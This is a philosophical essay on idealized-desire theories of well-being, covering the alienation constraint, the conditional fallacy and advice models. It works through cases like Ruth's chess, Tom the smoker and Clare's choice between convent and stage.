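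Fanciullo mainly doubts the formula for two other reasons. First, infants, cats and dogs don't seem able to value anything, but health and happiness are surely good for them. Second, he imagines someone who spends their life happily eating, dancing, reading and playing, but never takes the relevant valuing attitude toward this enjoyment. If nothing is good for a person unless they value it, this life is no better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. Some philosophers answer the point about infants by giving them a separate theory of well-being. That seems hard to accept, since we appear to mean the same thing when we say that health is good for a baby and that it is good for an adult.

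Under Fanciullo's own engagement constraint, the person must feel something positive, such as enjoyment, liking or an emotionally charged desire. A mere disposition to act isn't enough. He illustrates this with Warren Quinn's Radio Man, who turns on any radio he sees switched off, although he has no interest in music or news and sees nothing good in having radios on. Turning on another radio satisfies a desire of a sort, but doesn't seem to make him better off. Ann is similarly motivated to go to pointless meetings, although nothing about them appeals to her.

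The feeling doesn't have to be about the good itself. A man who places no value on friendship may still benefit from his friends, because having them brings him joy and affection. If Ruth loved the company at tournaments, Fanciullo's constraint would not rule out the chess, even if she cared nothing for the game. In the case as described, she feels nothing, so the constraint rules out the chess and captures the complaint that Ruth would get nothing from what Ruth-Plus wants for her.

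Fanciullo thinks that desire theorists can satisfy the constraint by counting only desires that involve feeling. This helps theories based on actual desires more than idealized ones. Ruth-Plus may warmly want the chess for Ruth, but Ruth will still feel nothing when she gets it. A defender of the idealized account would have to add that the actual person, not just her idealized self, must feel something.

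Alwood applies the affect version to Railton and reaches the same verdict. He argues that by "internal resonance" Railton means a kind of desire, not a felt quality, so a person could get what their idealized self wants for them and feel nothing. But "left cold" could mean either having no positive feeling or having a negative one. On the second reading, the constraint permits the chess if Ruth is merely indifferent to it, and rules it out only if tournaments bore or upset her. Alwood prefers the stricter reading, on which nothing benefits a person unless they have some positive experience regarding it.

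Many people will think this too strict, since it implies that a composer gains nothing if the work she hoped would last is still performed after her death. As Alwood acknowledges, James Griffin holds that someone who wants to accomplish something does not merely want a sense of accomplishment. Anyone who agrees can't object to Ruth's chess simply because she doesn't experience a benefit. They can still say that the composer cares about her music whereas Ruth doesn't care about chess, but this is the complaint about foreignness again.

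Alwood finds the notion of fit too metaphorical to support much. Chess doesn't fit Ruth's interests, but it might fit her talents, since she would become a strong player. He also sets aside the authority version, because objectivists about well-being deny that a person's attitudes have such authority, so a subjectivist who assumes it begs the question against them. That seems right about objectivists, but defenders of idealized accounts are usually subjectivists, who agree that a person's good depends on that person's attitudes. Ruth can therefore fairly ask them why Ruth-Plus's attitudes count as hers.

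### Does every theory allow some alienation?

Alwood argues that nobody should accept the alienation version, because every theory of well-being breaches it. In Alwood's example, John believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. Whenever one of his mundane desires is satisfied, he agrees that he got what he wanted but insists that this does nothing for him. A desire theorist has to say that John benefits and persistently fails to see it. Other theories will face similar cases, because anyone can hold a mistaken theory of well-being dogmatically. Alwood counts John as alienated from his good, so alienation can't show that something isn't good for a person.

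John's case is convincing as far as his judgements go. But he still wants the things he dismisses, and presumably enjoys some of them, whereas Ruth neither wants nor enjoys chess. Alwood extends the case by supposing that John's emotions also do not match his good. It is then less obvious that John benefits, and Alwood expects some readers to say so and turn to the affect version.

Railton can also reply that John denies his benefits because he holds a false theory, and that he would presumably stop denying them if he were rational and aware. Railton's original wording therefore handles John's case, since it allows for attractions that a mistake conceals. But the same wording also allows the chess to count. A defender of idealization needs to distinguish between correcting a mistake that keeps John from recognizing what he already responds to and giving Ruth-Plus a taste that Ruth doesn't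 have.

Desire theorists may mean only that a person can't be completely alienated from their good. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind such theories as the thought that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to their own. Alwood finds this weaker requirement plausible. John meets it, but it isn't clear that Ruth does, since her only link to the chess is that an improved version of her wants it for her.

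Van der Deijl raises a similar objection by asking when a person must be attracted to their good. Ben, a teenager, loves computer games and has no desire to study, go to college or have a professional job. His parents correctly predict that he will want these things later, and that his life will contain more satisfied desires if he studies now. On a desire theory that counts satisfaction over a whole life, studying is best for Ben, although neither the work nor the life it leads to attracts him now. In another of his cases, a reliable fortune-teller tells Sophie that her happy new relationship will end in a miserable marriage, and that she would do much better with her ex-boyfriend, whom she can't now imagine wanting.

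Van der Deijl uses these cases to separate two constraints. The broad constraint requires a good to attract a person both when it benefits them and when they are deciding whether to pursue it. Desire theories violate it, as Ben and Sophie show, and van der Deijl thinks it is too strong anyway. The narrow constraint requires the good to attract them only when it benefits them. Desire theories meet this one, because Ben will want his career by the time he has it. But the narrow constraint permits a great deal of alienation beforehand. Leaving someone you love for someone you don't is alienating even if you will feel differently in five years.

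He considers the reply that Ben must find something attractive about adult life, such as good food or a decent house. He answers with Abby, who is in Ben's position except that she sees the attraction a little. The prospect is almost as alien to her as it is to him. Dorsey suggests that degrees matter when he says that a person's relation to a good grows stronger the more they value it. If so, Ben's case is worse, since the option that is better for him attracts him less.

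Van der Deijl concludes that a wish to avoid alienation can't justify the narrow constraint. He compares Sophie with a woman who looks forward to piano lessons but finds them boring once they start. The narrow constraint implies that playing is not good for the pianist but allows that the ex-boyfriend is good for Sophie, who seems at least as alienated. This is a good argument if alienation is the only complaint. But the narrow constraint is plausible because the pianist gets nothing from playing, while Sophie will get something from the marriage.

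If Ruth would come to love chess after a year of tournaments, she would be like Ben, whose later wants will also be learned. Many people would then accept that chess was good for her, though Sidgwick, for one, would give no independent weight to a liking that the choice itself produced. But Ruth remains indifferent to chess however long she plays, and neither Ben's case nor Sophie's shows that a lasting failure to engage her is acceptable. Their cases do show that people can't reject an idealized account merely because it recommends something unappealing now, since simple desire theories do this too.

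### Does the intuition support subjectivism at all?

Dorsey, whom van der Deijl quotes, calls the constraint the subjectivist's "trump card" against apparent counterexamples. To use it this way, a subjectivist needs to state the underlying intuition without metaphors such as "fit". The statement also has to do more than restate subjectivism, and rival theories have to fail to satisfy it. Some critics of subjectivism doubt that any statement can meet all these conditions.

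The versions above give some support to this doubt. The authority version is explicit enough, but it comes close to asserting that a person's attitudes determine their good, which is what subjectivists set out to argue for. The versions about feeling add something, but hedonists can accept them. Van der Deijl argues that even an objective hedonist, who thinks pleasure is good for people whatever their attitude to it, meets the narrow constraint, because a pleasant feeling is attractive as a feeling. An ascetic may disapprove of the feeling and still find it attractive, much as a dieter may refuse a cake that looks delicious. Some objective-list theorists can accept these versions too. Fanciullo mentions Guy Fletcher's list of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, each of which involves some positive response from the person.

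None of this weakens Ruth's complaint, since a hedonist can press it as readily as a subjectivist. But it does make the complaint more awkward for defenders of idealized accounts, who often appeal to the same intuition against objective lists. They could require that A feel something positive in having what A+ wants for A. In that case, the chess would no longer count as good for Ruth. But then Ruth's capacity for enjoyment limits what Ruth-Plus can make good for her, and a hedonist will ask what Ruth-Plus's desire adds.

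## What is the conditional fallacy, and does asking for advice avoid it?

A defender of idealized accounts could accept that part of Ruth's good does not appeal to her. It is harder to accept an account that is wrong about things its own defenders agree are good for someone. Critics think many idealized accounts are wrong in this way because of their form. These accounts explain what is good for people as they are by what would be true if those people were different, and becoming different can change what is good for a person.

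### Shope's diagnosis

Philosophers often propose analyses of the form "P if and only if Q would hold were C the case". In *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, Shope (1978) gave the name "conditional fallacy" to a mistake that is easy to make in such analyses. Bringing about C might change whether P is true. If so, whether Q would hold under C depends on the changed situation, and the analysis may imply that P is false when it is actually true, or the reverse.

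Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* illustrates this with Mark Johnston's example of a shy chameleon. Suppose that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. The chameleon is green as it sits unobserved on a leaf, but it blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. The analysis therefore implies that the chameleon is red even when nobody is looking.

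Shope mostly discusses theories of knowledge, but he also finds the fallacy in Rawls's definition of "good". Rawls's chooser of a life plan already knows what he wants, so he doesn't need a year of trying different jobs to find out what suits him, or a friend who will tell him when he is deceiving himself. Most twenty-year-olds would benefit from both. But if their good is whatever belongs in the plan that the perfectly rational chooser would follow himself, neither is good for them. Rawls could answer that the chooser picks a plan for the actual, fallible twenty-year-old, but this makes the chooser something like an adviser.

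In a companion paper, *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, Shope (1978) argues that Rawls's and Brandt's definitions of a rational desire fail mainly because they rely on claims about what would happen. A belief may begin in prejudice and later gain the support of evidence, and Shope complains that Brandt ignores the corresponding possibility for desires. He also thinks that how the facts would affect a desire under Brandt's test matters less than whether the relevant factors have too little influence on the person in the actual situation. He tries definitions without any "would", but these raise so many further problems that he settles for saying that rational desires are those that manifest rationality, which he admits is unexciting.

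### The smoker

Suppose Tom smokes twenty cigarettes a day and is trying to stop. If he were fully informed and had all the facts about smoking vividly in mind, his craving would vanish. On the example model, what is good for Tom depends on what this idealized self, Tom-Plus, would want in Tom-Plus's own situation. Tom-Plus has no craving and therefore no use for nicotine patches, so the model implies that patches are worthless to Tom. But Tom plainly benefits from them, because he still has the craving that Tom-Plus lacks.

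The same problem arises with things that seem good in themselves. This matters because a defender might say that patches are only a means, whereas idealized accounts are theories of what is intrinsically good. After a long flight, relief from the craving is presumably good for Tom whether or not it leads to anything else, but Tom-Plus can't want relief from a craving he doesn't have. The same may be true of Railton's example of learning more, since Sobel, quoted in Robertson (2003), *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, thinks that gaining information can be intrinsically in our interest.

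It also doesn't help Brandt to say that the craving is irrational and that things which matter only because of an irrational desire don't count. Patches are good for Tom because he has a craving he would be better off without, so they help him even if the craving is irrational.

Removing learned desires makes failures of this kind common, because when someone loses a learned desire, many other things stop mattering to them too. Correcting one false belief about bus times, by contrast, would leave most of what is good for someone unchanged. A cellist benefits from a good bow, a teacher who is frank about her intonation, and a friend's company on the evening after a failed audition. If full information would remove her love of the cello, A+ has no use for any of them. A full-information theorist may accept that the bow is then not really good for her, since it only serves a desire that wouldn't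 survive the facts. The friend's company is more like the patches, because the cellist is unhappy and comfort is good for her whatever anyone thinks about the desire that made her unhappy.

So when an idealization removes a desire, the example model leaves out whatever helps people live with that desire or get rid of it. It makes the opposite mistake when the idealization adds desires, as with Shemmer's labourer and his mathematics. These errors are probably rarer with Brandt's modest idealization than with Railton's.

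### Smith's advice model

Michael Smith defended the advice model of reasons for action with a case adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player suffers a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would be calm and would want to walk over and shake the winner's hand. On the example model, the actual player therefore has a reason to walk over. But if she did, she could not stop herself from hitting her opponent.

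On the advice model, what a person has reason to do depends on what their fully rational self would want them to do in their actual circumstances. The rational player knows about the actual player's temper, so she wants the actual player to leave the court and calm down, which seems right. Railton's formula for a person's good has the same structure. It also gives the right result for Tom, because Tom-Plus knows that Tom craves cigarettes and will presumably want him to have the patches, and some relief after the flight.

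Suikkanen uses Smith's distinction between two perspectives to explain why this works. A+ occupies the evaluating perspective and evaluates A's actual circumstances. Making A+ fully rational doesn't change those circumstances, whereas looking at the chameleon changes the chameleon.

The example model can't be repaired by adding the player's temper to the circumstances in which we imagine her rational self. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, explains why, drawing on a remark by Bernard Williams about the perfectly wise person in Aristotle's ethics. A wise person can't be in circumstances that consist partly of someone's lack of wisdom. Similarly, we can't ask what Tom-Plus would do if he were overcome by the craving, because someone overcome by it isn't Tom-Plus. The advice model avoids this difficulty by letting the adviser and the person advised have different capacities.

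Suikkanen also describes two more general repairs, which suit well-being less well. Crispin Wright limits such analyses to cases in which the condition already holds. On this version, if normal observers are looking at a thing in standard conditions, it is red if and only if it looks red to them. This avoids the false implication about the unobserved chameleon because it implies nothing about unobserved things. An account of well-being with this restriction would apply only to people who are already fully informed, and nobody is. David Lewis requires that the underlying causes stay the same in the imagined conditions. For Tom, this would presumably mean imagining him fully informed but still with whatever causes his craving. That may be sensible, but it abandons the idea that information should be free to remove his desires.

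The advice model doesn't avoid the fallacy in every case either. Suikkanen points out that there are no fully rational chameleons to advise actual ones. He also considers Nicholas Southwood's theory of morality, on which an act is wrong if perfectly rational versions of us would agree to live by a code that forbids it. Since these people never settle disagreements by coercion, they don't need a rule against it, so the theory may fail to condemn coercion among us. Having them agree on how we are to live wouldn't fix this, because only we can make that agreement. Accounts of well-being don't face this obstacle, since one person can want something for another. But Matthew Bedke raises the puzzle of why a fully rational self would have any desires about what the actual self does, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) mentions. This puzzle does bear on whether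 A+ is a caring adviser.

### What if the adviser talks to the person?

The advice model avoids the fallacy only because the adviser never meets the person. Kate Manne has proposed a theory on which they do meet. She holds that a person has a reason to do something only if they would end up at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with them. This adviser is a flesh-and-blood human who has the relevant information and can reason as well as any human could. Manne also imagines the adviser as wise, virtuous and good at getting through to this particular person.

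Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, objects with the case of Mrs. Prideful, who can't stand the thought that anyone is more rational than she is. If she realized she was dealing with someone far more rational, she would become overwhelmingly depressed and lose all her ordinary cares. No actual person is that much more rational than she is, so she lives normally. When she is famished, she clearly has a reason to eat a snack, but after talking to the ideal adviser she would have no motivation to eat anything.

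In a second case, Ms. Introvert is lonely and has an excellent reason to call an old friend who is in town. But any conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after talking with the adviser she would not want to call the friend at all. Hyun, following Robert Johnson's description of the fallacy, argues that the error arises because having the conversation, the conditional's antecedent, is incompatible with having the motivation that is supposed to follow it.

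Manne suggests answering simpler cases of this kind by considering shorter conversations. Suppose a man holds a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. He has a reason to find out what is in it, but after a full conversation he would already know. In a shorter one, the adviser might say only that the drink isn't what he thinks it is and ask whether he would like to know more. Hyun accepts that this may work for the petrol, but it doesn't work for Mrs. Prideful, who becomes depressed at once, or for Ms. Introvert, if even the briefest exchange exhausts her.

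Hyun's cases are bizarre, but a proposed necessary condition has to hold in bizarre cases too. The cases don't refute Smith's or Railton's formulas, since a perfectly rational Mrs. Prideful can want her actual self to have a snack without ever speaking to her. But they do bear on Railton's claim that our idealized views would resonate with us as we now are. If this means that a person would find their good appealing on learning what their idealized self thinks, Mrs. Prideful is a counterexample. Learning about Mrs. Prideful-Plus might put her off food altogether, even though food is good for her and she enjoys it. So a defender of Railton should not use the person's reaction to the advice as the test of whether their good is alien to them.

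### Johnson's dilemma

Smith's model is a theory of reasons, and many philosophers think reasons have a special connection with motivation. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to decide to do it. He also held that reasons must be able to explain what people do. Philosophers call views of this kind internalism about reasons. On this view, a man who wants a gin and tonic but doesn't know his glass contains petrol has a reason not to drink it, because sound deliberation from his desire would lead him to put the glass down.

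Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, presents a dilemma for Smith. On the example model, if I have a reason to do something, my rational self would be moved to do it. On the advice model, my rational self only wants me to do it, which is not the same as being motivated to do it. As Tubert quotes him, having such a reason "does not imply that anyone at all desires to do those things". Johnson concludes that Smith isn't offering a version of internalism insofar as he connects reasons with advice, and that his model becomes the example model insofar as he connects them with motivation. Johnson prefers the example model, and thinks it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms.

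Another of Johnson's cases, a man who believes he is James Bond, makes the loss clearer. The man's delusion is surely a reason for him to see a psychiatrist. The example model fails to capture this reason, because his rational self has no delusion and feels no need of an appointment. The advice model captures it, since his rational self would want the deluded man to go. But it is hard to see how the deluded man could go for that reason, because if he fully accepted that he was deluded, he would no longer believe he was Bond. His rational self can't act on the reason either, since he has no delusion to treat.

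Sobel accepts this sort of result and gives up internalism instead. He calls a reason fragile if A has it but A+ lacks it, as with Tom's reason to buy patches. A reason is superfragile if a person can appreciate it only from a standpoint at which they no longer have it. He gives the possible example of a food with a singular taste, which people are glad to have tried once but never want to taste again. They don't know what makes it worth trying until they have tasted it, and by then they have no reason to try it.

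Robertson doesn't think these cases refute Williams. Someone who lacks certain information may have a fragile reason to go to the library, and awareness of their own ignorance could easily motivate them to go. The person who hasn't tried the food could be moved by hearing that it has a unique taste they have never experienced. She also thinks Sobel's general argument contains a logical slip. He claims that a superfragile reason can't both apply to someone and motivate them at the same time. This is compatible with Williams's requirement, which is only that if a consideration is a reason for a person, it could motivate them in some possible situation. Similarly, a carpenter who used one nail for a table leg could have used another, even though both nails couldn't have gone in the same place.

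The same point may apply to Bond, who might see a psychiatrist if his wife had made him suspect that he was deluded. To rule out this motive, we have to imagine a delusion so complete that he suspects nothing. Robertson constructs a case that excludes such partial awareness. Emma's brain makes her incapable of any sound deliberation. A pill will cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly about even one thing. Emma surely has a reason to take it, yet any version of her who deliberated soundly would refuse. Robertson offers this as an apparent counterexample to Williams, but isn't sure that it is a real one.

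These disputes mostly concern reasons for action, because they depend on the claim that a reason must be able to motivate. A treatment can benefit the man who thinks he is Bond even if no consideration in its favour could move him and his family has to trick him into the clinic. Emma benefits from her pill even if a nurse mixes it into her food. An idealized account of well-being can therefore accept the first horn of Johnson's dilemma without much difficulty, since it doesn't have to connect a person's good with anything that person could act on. Railton did accept a connection with what would appeal to a person, but this is less demanding than a connection with what they could act on. If the cured man is glad to be himself again, his good is not alien to him, although it was when the treatment started.

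### Tubert's defence

Tubert thinks Smith's model can keep the link with motivation if we specify what the adviser must hold constant. She distinguishes motivated desires, which depend rationally on other desires, from unmotivated ones, which don't. Someone who wants to take the number 5 bus because it goes to the beach has a motivated desire, and should lose it on learning that the bus goes elsewhere. A strong desire to be at the beach that someone just wakes up with is unmotivated. Reasoning can show that a motivated desire rests on a false belief or a mistake about means, or that the desire behind it has gone. Unmotivated desires can't be criticized in this way, so Tubert requires the adviser to treat them as part of the person's circumstances.

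In Tubert's version, a person, A, has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if and only if a version of A who deliberates soundly would advise A to do it in those circumstances. The circumstances include A's unmotivated desires and what A is capable of doing. Johnson's complaint that the model doesn't mention motivation then fails, because the advice must take account of A's existing motives. Tubert answers Sobel by arguing that an adviser who respects A's capacities will never recommend something on a ground that A couldn't recognize and respond to. Her requirement on explanation is that a consideration gives A a reason to act only if it motivates A to act in some possible situation where A's circumstances are held constant.

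This strengthens the link with motivation considerably. Philip Pettit and Smith had hoped to use the advice model for reasons that A is unable to recognize as well as for those that A can. Tubert replies that their adviser already takes the squash player's limitations into account, since they tell her not to shake hands because she can't control herself. It would therefore be arbitrary to ignore her inability to respond to certain considerations. One objection is that she has a reason to shake hands even if she can't do it safely. Tubert answers that nobody would advise a person to open their wings and fly to work.

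Tubert accepts that, on her view, a consideration is not a reason for someone who could not respond to it in their circumstances. If the deluded man is so convinced he is Bond that he cannot doubt it, his delusion gives him no reason to see a psychiatrist, though he may have another reason, such as headaches he wants to be rid of. Tubert doubts that anyone ever clearly has a reason they couldn't possibly respond to, but Emma's pill looks like such a case. Emma can swallow the pill, but she can't weigh up anything in its favour. Someone who thinks she obviously has a reason to take it will find Tubert's condition too strict.

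No similar restriction should apply to an account of well-being. If Tom is too confused to see why the patches would help him, he is harder to persuade, but the patches would help him just as much. Here it is better to limit the adviser to things that A can have and benefit from, whether or not A can see the point of them. Railton's formula also avoids another dispute about advice, because it refers to what A+ wants for A and not to what A+ would tell him. Eric Wiland observes that advisers sometimes recommend what they don't want, as when a therapist tells a couple to abstain from sex in the hope that they will have more of it. Tubert has to explain that this isn't advice in the relevant sense, but Railton doesn't.

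### What if the adviser has lost the desire?

The other half of Tubert's proposal, that the adviser must hold unmotivated desires constant, does matter for well-being. The squash player and Tom are easy cases for the advice model because their advisers still have the desires needed for the verdict. The calm player doesn't want anyone hurt. Tom-Plus has lost the craving but presumably wants Tom to be healthy and comfortable. In other cases, information might change the desires on which the advice depends.

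Some philosophers who prefer to start from a person's own deliberation argue that adviser accounts make an error closely related to the conditional fallacy, and that they can avoid it only by accepting the idea that motivates deliberative accounts. Ruth's case suggests how such an error could arise. Suppose that keeping the Sabbath is good for Ruth because she wants to keep it for its own sake. Ruth-Plus knows this but no longer wants to keep it herself, so whether she wants Ruth to keep it depends on whether she happens to care about satisfying desires she doesn't share. Making Ruth-Plus fully informed has changed the desires that are supposed to determine what is good for Ruth, without changing Ruth herself.

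This objection is weaker than the one about the patches, because everyone agrees that the patches are good for Tom. A full-information theorist can reject our assumption about Ruth and say that if her desire wouldn't survive the facts, it never made the Sabbath good for her. Critics who insist that it did are claiming that her actual intrinsic desires matter even when information would remove them. They may well be right, but they need a separate argument for that claim, which the objection about Tom doesn't require.

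Tubert's requirement would settle Ruth's case in her favour. Applied to well-being, it would make a thing good for A if a version of A who deliberates soundly, while holding A's unmotivated desires constant, would want A to have it. Ruth-Plus could then correct Ruth's mistakes about how to keep the Sabbath, but she couldn't replace it with chess tournaments unless chess served something else that Ruth wanted. This works only if Ruth-Plus reasons from Ruth's desires rather than merely knowing about them, as she already does in the original case. Tubert probably intends this stronger requirement, since she says that a model of internal reasons should keep a person's basic motivations constant and idealize only the reasoning that connects them with action.

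She also expects less of the adviser than Railton does. Her adviser needs only to have the relevant information and deliberate soundly about the matter at hand, and she hopes that this adviser would still be recognizably the same person. Robertson similarly suggests that an adviser might sometimes recognize a person's ignorance while sharing it. An adviser like this would have fewer occasions to lose desires, even without a rule against losing them.

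The rule preserves bad desires as well as good ones. Tubert thinks a craving for pickles gives a person a reason to eat some, so Tom's craving presumably gives him a reason to smoke. A defender can accept this and say that his health matters more. The drinker who wants oblivion is a harder case, because if nothing else in his life matters to him as much, the adviser may have to recommend drink. Still, an adviser who holds intrinsic desires constant need not approve every act they prompt. Sobel's woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart for its own sake, but an adviser who also considers her desire to be happy would tell her not to.

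Many learned desires start as means and become ends, which raises a further question about which ones Tubert counts as motivated. A girl may take up the cello to please her mother and still be playing for love of it thirty years after her mother's death. Tubert defines a motivated desire as one that depends rationally on another, and the cellist's no longer does. On that definition A+ has to keep it, and also has to keep the desire of Piper's stockbroker for his work if he has come to love it for its own sake. If a desire instead counted as motivated because of how it began, A+ could discard the cellist's, since Tubert says that a motivated desire gives no reasons when the desire behind it has gone and the person hasn't noticed.

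## Can an idealized self speak for the actual person?

Tom-Plus needs some medical knowledge and a good idea of what a craving feels like to advise Tom about nicotine patches. Advice about how to live requires far more knowledge. To say whether a twenty-year-old woman would be better off in a convent or on the stage, her idealized self has to know what fifty years of each would be like for her. Several critics doubt that anyone could know this. They also doubt that the woman would have a reason to listen to someone who did, or that such an adviser would want what benefits her.

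### Knowing every life from the inside

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. The idealized self, A+, has to rank whole lives. A description can't convey what a life is like, just as it can't convey the taste of pineapple, so A+ apparently has to experience the lives himself. *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern's reconstruction of the argument on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways of doing this. A+ could live the lives one after another, or he could live each one with no memory of the others and recall them all at the end.

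Clare is the woman of twenty, and Clare-Plus is her idealized self. If Clare-Plus lives the lives in sequence, she might act for fifty years and then enter the convent. Her memories of applause and hotel rooms may make the silence feel like a relief or a punishment. Clare would enter without those memories and experience the silence differently. Reversing the order would instead distort Clare-Plus's experience of acting. In his 2009 paper, Sobel recalls making this point with first kisses. Someone who has had many kisses can't experience another the way a person who had never kissed anyone would.

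Amnesia removes this distortion, since Clare-Plus now enters the convent as Clare would. But she must then recover her memories and compare the two lives. As a nun she thought worldly success was empty, and as an actress she thought convents were a waste of people's lives, so her verdict depends on whose view she adopts. She might judge from some new standpoint, but she would have formed it by suddenly remembering several lifetimes, which is no part of either life. As Shemmer summarizes the difficulty, she would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, and taking up one excludes the other. He thinks the argument succeeds against the usual formulation of full-information theories.

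Professional tasters face a small version of the same problem. Sobel describes how a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best would clean the palate between flavours, keep the person equally hungry and vary the order. Amnesia does for Clare-Plus what a clean palate does for the taster. But the taster can then compare the flavours from memory, because eating vanilla doesn't change his view of what ice cream should be like, whereas fifty years in a convent would probably change Clare's view of what a life should be like.

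A defender can accept an imperfect comparison of lives. Gwern reports that Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis, proposes comparing lives two at a time and using points to settle ties. Campbell thinks the ranking should be accurate but needn't be perfectly precise, and he notes that we can't compare ice creams perfectly either. Gwern goes further and rejects the assumption that the adviser must never err. He thinks it would count against every moral system, because we can always construct a situation in which someone following the system gets something wrong.

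Allowing the adviser to make errors makes sense if she is trying to find out something that is true whatever she wants. It is awkward for a strict subjectivist, who holds that Clare-Plus's wants settle what is good for Clare, because it isn't clear what Clare-Plus could be wrong about. She could misremember the convent, but then we would want to know what she would have preferred if she had remembered it properly, and this brings back the adviser with a perfect memory. Railton can allow errors more easily because he thinks facts about Clare explain Clare-Plus's verdict.

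One reader of Gwern's post suggests that some lives may be incomparable. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some would recommend another, a theory of well-being doesn't have to rank the two, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head. I think this is Railton's best reply. Every informed version of Lonnie would presumably recommend clear fluids, so that recommendation would stand. The drawback is that the theory would leave gaps in choices like Clare's, where people most want to know what would be good for them.

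Another reply is that A+ doesn't need to live the lives. Anton Tupa, whose 2006 thesis Gwern also describes, thinks an adviser could assess a life without adopting its point of view, and doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. Clare-Plus could know that Clare would be contented in the convent and excited on the stage, much as a good biographer might. That seems enough for many decisions. But she would still have to weigh contentment against excitement, and the nun and the actress may weigh them differently.

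*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) raises more practical worries. According to Gwern, these include that it would take lifetimes to learn enough, and that the verdict might change as more information came in. The obvious answer is to give A+ a larger and faster mind. Gwern reports that Loeb resists this answer, but Gwern dismisses the laws of psychology as only one of many possibilities that the laws of physics allow. Gwern may be right about physics, but an adviser who avoids Sobel's argument because her mind no longer works like a human one is very different from Clare.

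In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible ones available. He added that an idealization loses its best rationale to the extent that it can't give the idealized self, A+, an accurate picture of the options.

### Would the person recognize the adviser?

Rosati starts from the common thought that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about all of them at once. She calls the person who has this information the Ideal Advisor. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati objects first that a person may not care what the Advisor wants, and then that the Advisor can't exist.

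The first argument depends on the claim that understanding some facts requires particular emotional capacities. For example, a man with no empathy might freely point out his friends' faults. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, his idealized self has to empathize with them. This would add to what he knows, but it would also change the trait his friends would probably mention first if asked to describe him. His idealized self may now want him to be gentler, but the man may not be moved by this. In Norlin's summary, he has no more reason to obey than someone who hates chocolate has to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to.

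This is why Rosati thinks full information undermines the adviser's authority. Shemmer quotes her as saying a person might contend that the fully informed person is "not really her". Murphy quotes a related remark by Sobel, that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

Rosati's other argument is close to Sobel's, but it concerns character more than memory. A person doesn't need different tastes to choose between licorice and peach ice cream. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them, and normally a person has to be of a certain sort to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her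 own. She may therefore have no basis for preferring either life, whereas Sobel's Clare-Plus has too many verdicts.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He also considers it an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted. Some presumably would. Patients follow the advice of doctors who are nothing like them, and the man might follow his idealized self's advice because it has been right before. But doctors mostly advise patients on how to get something they already want. The man's idealized self wants him to change what he cares about, and having been right about diet or money gives it little authority on that.

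Rosati does not insist that the adviser be the same person as A in the ordinary sense. According to Shemmer, she would grant authority to the fully informed standpoint as long as it answered the concerns that made us look for it. She doubts that we could be sure it did, because full information would change someone's personality so much that it might introduce traits the person would rightly find repugnant.

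She also argues that full-information accounts can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu (1997) replies that someone's personal ideals are part of their motivational system. If the blunt man wishes he were kinder, his idealized self resembles the person he would like to become, and he has a reason of his own to listen to that self. This reply seems right, and it explains why people willingly undergo education or therapy that will change them, but it doesn't help with a man who is proud of his frankness.

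The other solution is to give the idealized self less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to accounts on which A+ knows everything about A's options. Rosati might accept an account on which A+ knew only what A is capable of knowing. She writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. An adviser with this limited knowledge might be unable to feel the friends' discomfort, but she could notice that they had stopped calling and that the man was lonely, and he may not need to be told more than that.

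A similar gap appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He calls the gap "distance", and says it is tremendous between Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and a version of Fred who could specify how to program one.

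### Would the adviser wish the person well?

A person can want something for someone without wanting what is good for them. Shemmer imagines John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. We wouldn't conclude from this that cleaning the path is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if A+ wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A, we should conclude that A+ has a perverse desire to see A suffer. Defenders of the advice model rely on A+'s goodwill toward A, but Ruth's case suggested that full information doesn't guarantee goodwill.

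Sobel's most extreme case is an adviser who wishes A dead. Many people say that they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. A+, whose powers are far greater than A's, may see A's mind much as we see a badly damaged one, and so might want A not to go on living. If Railton's formula applied without restriction, an early death would then be good for A, even though A is healthy and enjoys his life. Gwern dismisses the suggestion as an obvious anthropomorphism. That might be a fair complaint if the adviser were a machine, but A+ is an idealized human being, so it is reasonable to ask how a human would react.

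Railton can say that a fully informed A+ would also know what A's life is like for A. Brain damage is dreadful partly because the person has lost so much, but A has lost nothing. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so A+ may be horrified at the thought of becoming A even though A has nothing to be horrified about. A+ would know he had this tendency, but knowing about it needn't remove the wish, since the wish involves no factual error and no mistake about means.

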